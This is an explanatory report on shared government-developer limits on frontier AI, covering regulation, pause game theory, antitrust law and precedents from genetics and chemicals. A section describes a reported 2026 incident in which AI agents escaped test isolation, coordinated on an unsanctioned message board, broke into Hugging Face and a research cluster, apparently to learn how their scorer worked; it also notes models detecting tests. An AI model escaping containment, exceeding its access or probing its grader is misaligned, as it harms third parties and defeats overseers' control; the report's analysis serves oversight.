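# Shared limits on AI adopted by governments and developers, and whether they have constrained frontier development

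## What a shared limit on AI is, and how to tell whether it constrains

A shared limit on AI is a restriction on building or releasing AI that at least one government and several developers have accepted, whether or not it is law. This report covers limits on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and on frontier developers, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments and developers have made joint promises about these models since 2023. In late 2026 several company heads and governments went further and called for common limits on how fast and how far the models advance.

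It is much easier to confirm that a company signed a commitment than to find out whether signing it changed what the company trained or released. A company can keep a promise in full without doing anything differently. Distinguishing a promise that was merely kept from one that changed the company's behavior takes some knowledge of how frontier models are developed.

### How developers make a frontier model, and where a limit can take hold

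A developer first trains a model by running enormous quantities of text, code and images through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of connection strengths, called weights. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the network makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The next stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used, so a cap on the size of the initial training run would miss much of it.

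Employees often use a model before anyone else can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these internal copies tend to have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version. Some can read the company's private code or launch training runs. Meanwhile, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and may let a government body or an outside tester examine it before the public can use it, which is called pre-release testing. The developer then releases the model by either selling access through its own servers or publishing the weights for anyone to download. It can later withdraw a model that runs on its servers, but nobody can recall published weights.

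A limit can apply at any of these points. An authority could cap the computing power used in a training run, require tests partway through it, restrict what a model may do inside the company, or control its release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which regulators would decide whether to authorise a high-risk model, and could require the developer to do more tests, add safeguards or train the model further. Developers have also set their own limits in safety frameworks, which are published policies that name capability thresholds and set out what the company will do when it reaches them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which agreed safeguards must be in place before work or release continues. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

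Kwon and Casper compared the European Union's AI Act, the California and New York laws and a US federal bill, and found that obligations apply mainly once a model is made available to outside users. They trace this to product law, which assumes that products cause harm once they are on the market. That assumption fits AI badly, because the models a company uses in-house help determine the models it will sell next. Some of the texts do mention internal use, but the two US state laws, for example, don't define "extensively", a key word for deciding when their rules apply.

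A further weakness of thresholds is that they are only as reliable as the tests used to measure the ability in question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's performance or risk in real use, and that models can now more often tell when they are being tested.

### Two meanings of control

People use "control of AI" to mean two things. One is control of an AI system's behaviour, which covers whether the system does what its operators intend and whether they can stop it when it does not. Engineers work on this through alignment (training a model to act on human intentions and values) and monitoring. The other is society's control of how fast and in what direction companies develop AI. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes much the same division in *An Alien Mind*. He wants both to strengthen alignment and monitoring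 as the models improve and to coordinate a slowdown in development until there is confidence in those measures.

Society's control over AI development is different from operators' control over their models, and either can exist without the other. A company could build perfectly obedient models at a pace, and for purposes, that no electorate had any part in choosing. A country could also regulate its developers strictly and still end up with a model that its operators can't control. Shared limits are a way for society to control development, though people usually want them because they fear how the systems will behave.

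Two developments in 2026 explain why people now speak of regaining that control. One is that AI does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. The company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research staff were running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as three days of research output for every human day, which is too strong because the figure measures effort, not results. People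 still set the priorities at both companies, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Researchers disagree about how close this comes to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models that then do the same. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote of a "hype train". However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving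 rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

Even if the sceptics are right about full automation, society could still lose control of AI if new models arrive faster than legislatures and testers can deal with them. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, takes that view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. He calls for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons is that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and public deliberation takes time.

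The other development was a break-in in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in the test from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got round both restrictions and, from 10 July, used leaked credentials and security flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They obtained a limited amount of private data there. Agents then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later.

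Two researchers from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had sanctioned. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Its main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

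No person directed any of this, so it was a failure of control over behaviour. It also bears on society's control, mainly because the model behind most of the activity was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, running with reduced safeguards. A limit that applied only at release would not have covered it. The company's internal checks also failed to catch the problem in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, from OpenAI's own technical account, that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

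OpenAI described the July incident as a "warning shot" and afterwards paused some of its training. The National (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Amodei gave the break-in as his second reason for slowing down. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company.

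"Regaining" control may be inaccurate, since it implies that society once had control. At the start of 2026, AI risk management was still largely voluntary, and a few legal regimes were only beginning to require some of the practices.

### From voluntary commitment to law

Arrangements between governments and developers range from voluntary commitments to enforceable laws. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, and no authority can penalise the company merely for breaking it. In co-regulation, a law sets a duty, a public authority enforces it, and companies help write the detailed rules. In full state regulation, the state writes the detailed rules itself.

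| Form | Who promises or sets the rule | Who checks | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company, often at a government's request | The company, and any outsiders it lets in | No authority; customers, staff and the press can react |
| Co-regulation | A legislature sets the duty; companies help write the detail | A public authority, working largely from company documents | The authority, by fine or order |
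| Law with rules set by the state | A legislature or agency | A public authority, sometimes through auditors or inspectors | The authority or a court, by fine, order or prohibition |

The investigation at OpenAI is a good example of voluntary checking. OpenAI invited the three researchers, who spent six days on its premises with access to over a thousand full transcripts. The company could redact any non-public information from what they published, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit that, while editing, they were aware that a report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their findings. A public inspector with a right of entry would have much less reason to worry about this.

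Europe's AI Act, together with its code of practice, is the main example of co-regulation. On paper, its requirements apply well before a model is released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites measures in the code that require a developer to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue development only if it has determined that they are acceptable. But the developer makes that determination itself, and Kwon and Casper note that it also decides which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment. They also found no mechanism for independent verification in either the California or the New York statute.

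Co-regulation and law both produce binding limits, which an authority can enforce by fine, order or prohibition. Pachocki wants to turn the existing safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce. But whether a limit constrains development depends as much on its content as on its legal force. A company can obey a law that requires a published document and still not change any model, whereas a voluntary pause stops a training run if the company keeps to it. Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

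### A test in five steps

To find out whether an arrangement constrained anyone, it helps to ask five questions in order.

1. Did the parties sign the promise, or did the law come into force?
2. Did the companies produce the documents they had promised, such as safety frameworks or test reports?
3. Did practice change, for instance in who tests a model, when, and with what access?
4. Did a developer delay, alter or stop a training run or a release?
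5. Can anyone trace that to the arrangement, and not to commerce or an accident?

Signatures and documents are public, but changes in practice are only partly visible, often only through the company's own account. Delays are even harder to detect, because a developer need not tell anyone about a model it has not announced, and a missed release date may just mean that the model wasn't good enough yet.

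The fifth question raises the counterfactual problem, because saying that an arrangement caused a delay requires a claim about what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. OpenAI's restriction of Astra, a model it was preparing for release, illustrates the difficulty. On 7 August 2026, early evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities as defined in the company's safety framework. OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, according to OpenAI. The threshold seems to have constrained work on those models, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction also came less than three weeks after OpenAI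 had discovered the break-in, while it was tightening security throughout the company. It might have restricted Astra even without a framework, though the framework may be why it acted within days.

We can't observe what the developer would have done that August without the arrangement, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence. If the developer cited the arrangement as its reason at the time, that is some evidence that the arrangement constrained it. It is stronger evidence if competitors outside the arrangement carried on as before despite facing the same market and the same news.

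## Why governments and developers might need to adopt limits together

A working limit on frontier AI needs someone who can enforce it and someone who understands what it restricts. Governments have the power to enforce and developers have most of the understanding, which is the basic case for having both adopt the same limits. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and the frontier moves on without it.
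2. Developers can't easily solve this among themselves, because they have no power to punish one another and an agreement to slow down may be illegal.
3. A government can compel every developer in its jurisdiction, but it lacks the information, staff and speed to design and check a limit by itself.
4. A limit that both adopt could therefore work where either would fail alone.

The evidence that slowing down alone is futile comes mostly from developers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation Anthropic wants. The paper also describes the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people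 signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to developers' lack of confidence that the others would follow. Amodei argues instead that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, the letter's failure is only weak evidence that competition keeps developers from pausing.

Anthropic acknowledges that no institution, including any government, yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. Legislation is also slow compared with AI progress. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If a bill took two years to pass and come into force, task length would double six times in that period, making the tasks 64 times as long. Public agencies would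 also struggle to compete for staff. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a critique of Amodei's plan, mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000.

The case for governments and developers adopting limits together rests partly on governments' limited capacity to regulate AI in 2026, which could change. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently later. A government that did this would depend less on developers' help.

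### A game with two developers

Felstead quotes a paper by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others that calls the race to the bottom on safety a "collective action problem". All the developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes it does better by defecting. An example with invented numbers shows what it would take for them to cooperate. Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoff in two versions of the game, known as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

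| This developer | Its rival | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

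Suppose a government imposes a penalty *f* on a developer that races, and catches a racer with probability *p*. The average penalty for racing is *pf*. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 4 − *pf* and holding back is worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 − *pf* and holding back is worth 0. In both cases, holding back is better once *pf* exceeds 1. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be above 4, which is more than a developer can gain by racing while its rival holds back. If inspectors catch 80 percent of breaches, a penalty above 1.25 is enough.

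The penalty also has to grow with the prize. If a lone racer stood to get 13 instead of 4, *pf* would have to exceed 10, so the penalty would have to be above 40 if the chance of detection were 25 percent. A company that expects to dominate much of the economy might treat any realistic fine as a business expense. An order to stop the training run would probably work better then.

Developers could in theory hold back without a government if they play the game repeatedly and each threatens to race forever once the other has raced. Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. Holding back forever is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), while racing now and facing a racing rival ever after is worth 4 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good when *d* is one third or more, which isn't a demanding condition. But the threat works only if developers can see each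 other's behaviour and if racing once doesn't end the game. Recursive self-improvement could end it, since a developer whose models build better models might gain a lead so large that no rival could punish it for racing.

The stag hunt changes two payoffs. Both developers now get 4 if both hold back, and a lone racer gets only 3, perhaps because it fears an accident with its own model. Racing no longer dominates, and each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, so holding back is better when *q* is above one half. Both will then hold back if each is confident enough that the other will, so verification may be enough without penalties.

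One developer with prisoner's dilemma payoffs is enough to prevent mutual restraint. It will race whatever the others do, and a rival with stag hunt payoffs that knows this will race too, because racing gives it a payoff of 1 and holding back gives it 0. So a group may still need penalties because of one member, even if most of its developers would gladly hold back.

### Which game developers are in

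Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A developer in a stag hunt would behave this way, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to make the same statement, since it gains most when its rivals stop and it continues. Support for a binding law doesn't show which game a developer is in either, because developers in both would gain from a law that held everyone back.

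The failure of the 2023 letter is also consistent with both games. Developers may have preferred to race whatever others did, or they may have been willing to stop but doubted that others would.

Better evidence would come from what a developer does after it has good reason to believe that its rivals have stopped. If it holds back although nobody would punish it for racing, its payoffs look like those of the stag hunt. If it looks for exceptions, moves work to models outside the agreement or resists inspection, penalties are probably necessary. Burdensome steps that a developer takes in advance are also some evidence. One example is Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access close to an employee's. Against that, Karpf observes that Amodei's worries have not led him to delay Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Neither is decisive, since a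 company can accept inspectors without slowing down, and can want a slowdown while raising money in case it doesn't happen.

### What competition law forbids

Even developers that trusted one another might not be free to agree on a slowdown. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as one, because rivals would be promising each other to hold back new models.

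The risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. He compares three versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This raises little legal concern, because there is no agreement.
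- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, although one company's failed test still cuts another company's output.
- The developers sign a formal agreement to pause together. A court might well condemn this per se.

The features that keep developers to a pause, such as notification, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Developers in the stag hunt need that verification to trust one another.

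Arguing that a pause is needed for safety might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient towards a monitored pause, because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages and suits by US state attorneys general, who don't answer to the federal agencies.

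Four AI subscribers filed the first such suit on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue the companies agreed to slow development and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

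The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They argue that the companies knew the legal risk because Amodei had written that some conversations between developers would need a government waiver. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the work need not wait for an exemption, which the plaintiffs treat as proof of intent. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which seems more awkward for the defence than the essay. A complaint is only an allegation, and praising a rival's essay does not amount to a contract. Still, the case shows the kind of legal claim that a developer's general counsel has to worry about.

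European law is, if anything, more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, such as those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pact to slow AI would have a very different purpose, but it would also limit technical development. To defend such an agreement, companies must prove that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place.

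### What a mandate, an exemption or advance clearance changes

The most far-reaching option is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Felstead argues that this would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. It would also supply the penalty for defecting that is needed to overcome the prisoner's dilemma. He calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

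An antitrust exemption would remove developers' liability for certain kinds of cooperation but leave them to decide whether to cooperate. Amodei asked for a narrow one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier secured such an exemption in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not enacted one when the four subscribers sued in September. Its political prospects look poor. Huamani quotes Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, who said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one, and Law360 reported the administration's view under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An exemption would also not stop a developer that prefers to race, because it permits an agreement without enforcing it.

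Advance clearance offers even less protection. A company can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion, on a planned agreement. A favourable answer means the agency doesn't currently intend to sue, but private plaintiffs still can. Many of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) nevertheless preferred advance clearance or general guidance, and almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

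General guidance is currently scarce. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration withdrew the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors because it considered them no longer reliable. The agencies opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. In its submission, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for safe harbours, which are types of conduct the agencies promise not to challenge, for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed one for research collaborations with up to 25 percent of a market, a share that the leading AI developers together would almost certainly exceed. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, proposed that the agencies ask whether a collaboration harms consumers, for example by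 restricting output or suppressing innovation. A pacing agreement restricts output on purpose, so its defenders would have to show that consumers gain overall.

Sharing safety research carries much less antitrust risk. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. They can probably compare test methods and warn one another of dangers without new legislation, but an enforceable agreement on how fast to develop AI may require it.

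### Objections about who writes the rules

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, suspects that the companies want protection from competitors. He said that firms asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, compares this with makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could get through it.

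The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed exempting companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold from licences and audits. This would protect most start-ups but do less for a challenger about to reach the frontier, the competitor incumbents have most reason to fear. A mandate that doesn't permit companies to make private deals answers Ferguson better, although they could still lobby over where the threshold goes.

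Karpf goes further and objects to companies helping to shape their own regulation at all. He grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replies that banks have them only because the government requires it. He argues that evaluators paid much less than the engineers they work beside would soon apply for jobs at the company, while evaluators paid the same would depend on the company's funders. He thinks Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, is a more likely precedent.

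Karpf's objection is a strong argument against self-regulation. It gets some support from the investigators of OpenAI's July break-in, who admitted that concern about future invitations had affected some of their judgement calls. The objection is weaker against joint adoption, because a legislature could set the duty and a public body could choose and pay the evaluators, while developers supplied access, test results and technical advice. Karpf also wants more aggressive enforcement by the FTC, and an agency can't enforce much against companies whose models it doesn't understand. His objection does rule out giving developers the final word on the threshold, the test or the choice of tester.

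### Objections about escape and measurement

A limit binds only the people and companies that an authority can enforce it against. Developers abroad may ignore it, and anyone can go on using and modifying a model whose weights are already public. In the game, an outsider that races can lead developers inside the agreement to resume racing.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, answers that advanced AI depends on specialised chips from only a handful of companies. Governments could require developers to account for the computing power they use, cap it for both training and running models, and enforce the caps partly through security features in the chips. This seems to be the best reply for new frontier models, but it does little about model weights already in circulation. OpenAI also conceded in 2023 that the cost of building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, falls every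 year. Such a limit therefore gains time, and how much depends on how far behind the developers outside it are. A later section considers whether the United States and China could agree on one.

Measurement may be the harder problem. In 2023 OpenAI suggested limiting the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year". It did not name a unit for capability, though it thought tracking computing power and energy would help. Computing power is easier to measure than capability but is only a proxy for it, since a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing power.

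In the game, poor measurement means that penalties must be larger to deter racing. If inspectors also punish compliant developers with probability *e*, holding back carries an average penalty of *e* × *f*, and the condition for restraint becomes (*p* − *e*) × *f* > 1. If inspectors catch 25 percent of racers but also punish 15 percent of those who hold back, the penalty has to exceed 10 instead of 4. If a test could not distinguish between the two groups, no penalty would be large enough to deter racing. This is a reason to combine several measures and to put evaluators where they can watch the training process, as Amodei proposes, instead of relying on one score at the end.

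### Objections about delay, and the case for a halt

Slowing AI also delays any benefits it brings. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Winter and Bullock argue that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. That may be true of building up a regulator, but a limit on pace is meant to slow development.

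Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much risk it removes. To illustrate roughly, suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years unless a catastrophe at the start wiped them all out. Giving up one of those years would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny, or that the research would achieve little in that time, should reject the delay. The calculation also leaves out fairness to the people who would die during the delay.

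Anthropic warns that if a slowdown lets "the least cautious actors" catch up, it could leave everyone less safe. To avoid this, Amodei proposes starting with developers in democratic countries, slowing down without giving up the American lead, and seeking wider agreement as far as governments can verify it. These developers could then slow down only as much as that lead allows, unless others slow down too.

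Aguirre wants governments to prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or beyond the best human level. He argues that people couldn't control a superhuman system of this kind, and that even an obedient one would concentrate power and displace much human work. He thinks slowing development would only delay these outcomes a little. He therefore proposes hard caps on computing power, backed by strict liability for harm and by safety guarantees that developers must give before they build the most dangerous systems. Developers could still make powerful tools that lack the full combination of traits.

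OpenAI argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Aguirre again points to the chip supply, which governments can watch more easily than every programmer. The two sides disagree about whether such control would last and whether more time would make superhuman AI controllable. Aguirre leaves open the possibility of building more powerful systems once people have the scientific understanding and institutions to do it safely. Until then he would not allow them, whereas pacing lets development continue as long as the safeguards keep up.

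## Shared limits in genetics, chemicals and nuclear power

Biologists, chemical companies and nuclear utilities all accepted joint limits on dangerous work decades before AI developers did. Researchers have had time to study what happened afterwards, and the test is again whether anyone acted differently because of the limits.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copied it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes the fear that dangerous genes, such as those for cancer or drug resistance, might cross between species and escape from a laboratory.

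In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg brought together a small group of leading scientists in the field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their open letter, published in *Science* on 26 July, asked colleagues to put off some recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the moratorium applied only to the most dangerous experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, or linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

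Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and states that it was "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this probably means that no violations were discovered.

The conference took place at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975, seven months after the letter. About 150 scientists and some lawyers attended. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record almost unanimous agreement that every experiment needed adequate containment. Containment could be physical, such as sealed laboratories, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The conference replaced the pause with safeguards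 that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

The moratorium stopped work, and the stop is unusually easy to attribute to it because no law required one, no accident had happened, and the scientists had no commercial reason to wait. It helped that the people asking for the pause were the ones who would otherwise have done the experiments. The 2023 open letter to AI developers, which led to no pause, came mostly from people who did not work for them.

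Berg's group had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, to appoint a committee to draft guidelines. The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 that prohibited a few kinds of experiment and set containment levels for the rest. They were not a statute, but any institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow them or risk losing its grants. This was a serious penalty for a university biology department, and the government could impose it without waiting for Congress.

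Private firms that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines. Genentech, one of the first companies to commercialise the technique, started in the same year the guidelines were issued. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered bills to extend the rules to industry but passed none. The NIH later offered companies a procedure for complying voluntarily. It relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s, as scientists came to think that the risks were smaller than they had feared.

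### What chemical companies promised

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and in US polls favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. At the end of the 1980s the industry's US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded by launching a programme called Responsible Care and requiring its members to take part.

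*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the ten guiding principles and six codes that members signed up to, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered what a company should do and whom it should employ, but did not set emissions levels. For example, a member had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which it could in principle do by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law often restricts the penalties that companies can impose on one another.

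Researchers could check the results using a federal register called the Toxic Release Inventory. Since 1987, US manufacturing plants above a certain size have had to report their emissions of listed chemicals, whether or not they belong to any programme. King and Lenox used the register to follow 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. They counted a plant as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than predicted.

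Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began. Their annual improvement was then slower by about a ninth of the standard deviation across companies. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that method depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. But after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members. Members' emissions did fall, so the programme would have appeared to work if judged on those alone. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve the performance of non-members, perhaps by directing outside pressure towards them.

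This comparison has a selection problem. If companies with stubborn pollution join to look better, members will do badly even if the programme helps them a little. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make membership more likely but should not otherwise affect a plant's pollution. Suppose local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey makes the company more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member's plant too, for reasons unrelated to conditions there. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads from one plant to the other, because the pressure in New Jersey would then affect pollution in Louisiana whether or not the company joined.

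The sample covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of that decline.

The exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. An earlier working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. Its main estimate ranged from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, which is consistent with no effect. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

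The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied the same industry over the same years and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, still found a reduction, though a smaller one of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A plausible explanation for the contrast with emissions is that members had their own reasons to follow the safety codes, since an explosion damages the owner's plant and injures its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

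The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Protecting that reputation was one of the association's aims from the start, and it could do this without reducing pollution.

### Adding outside certification

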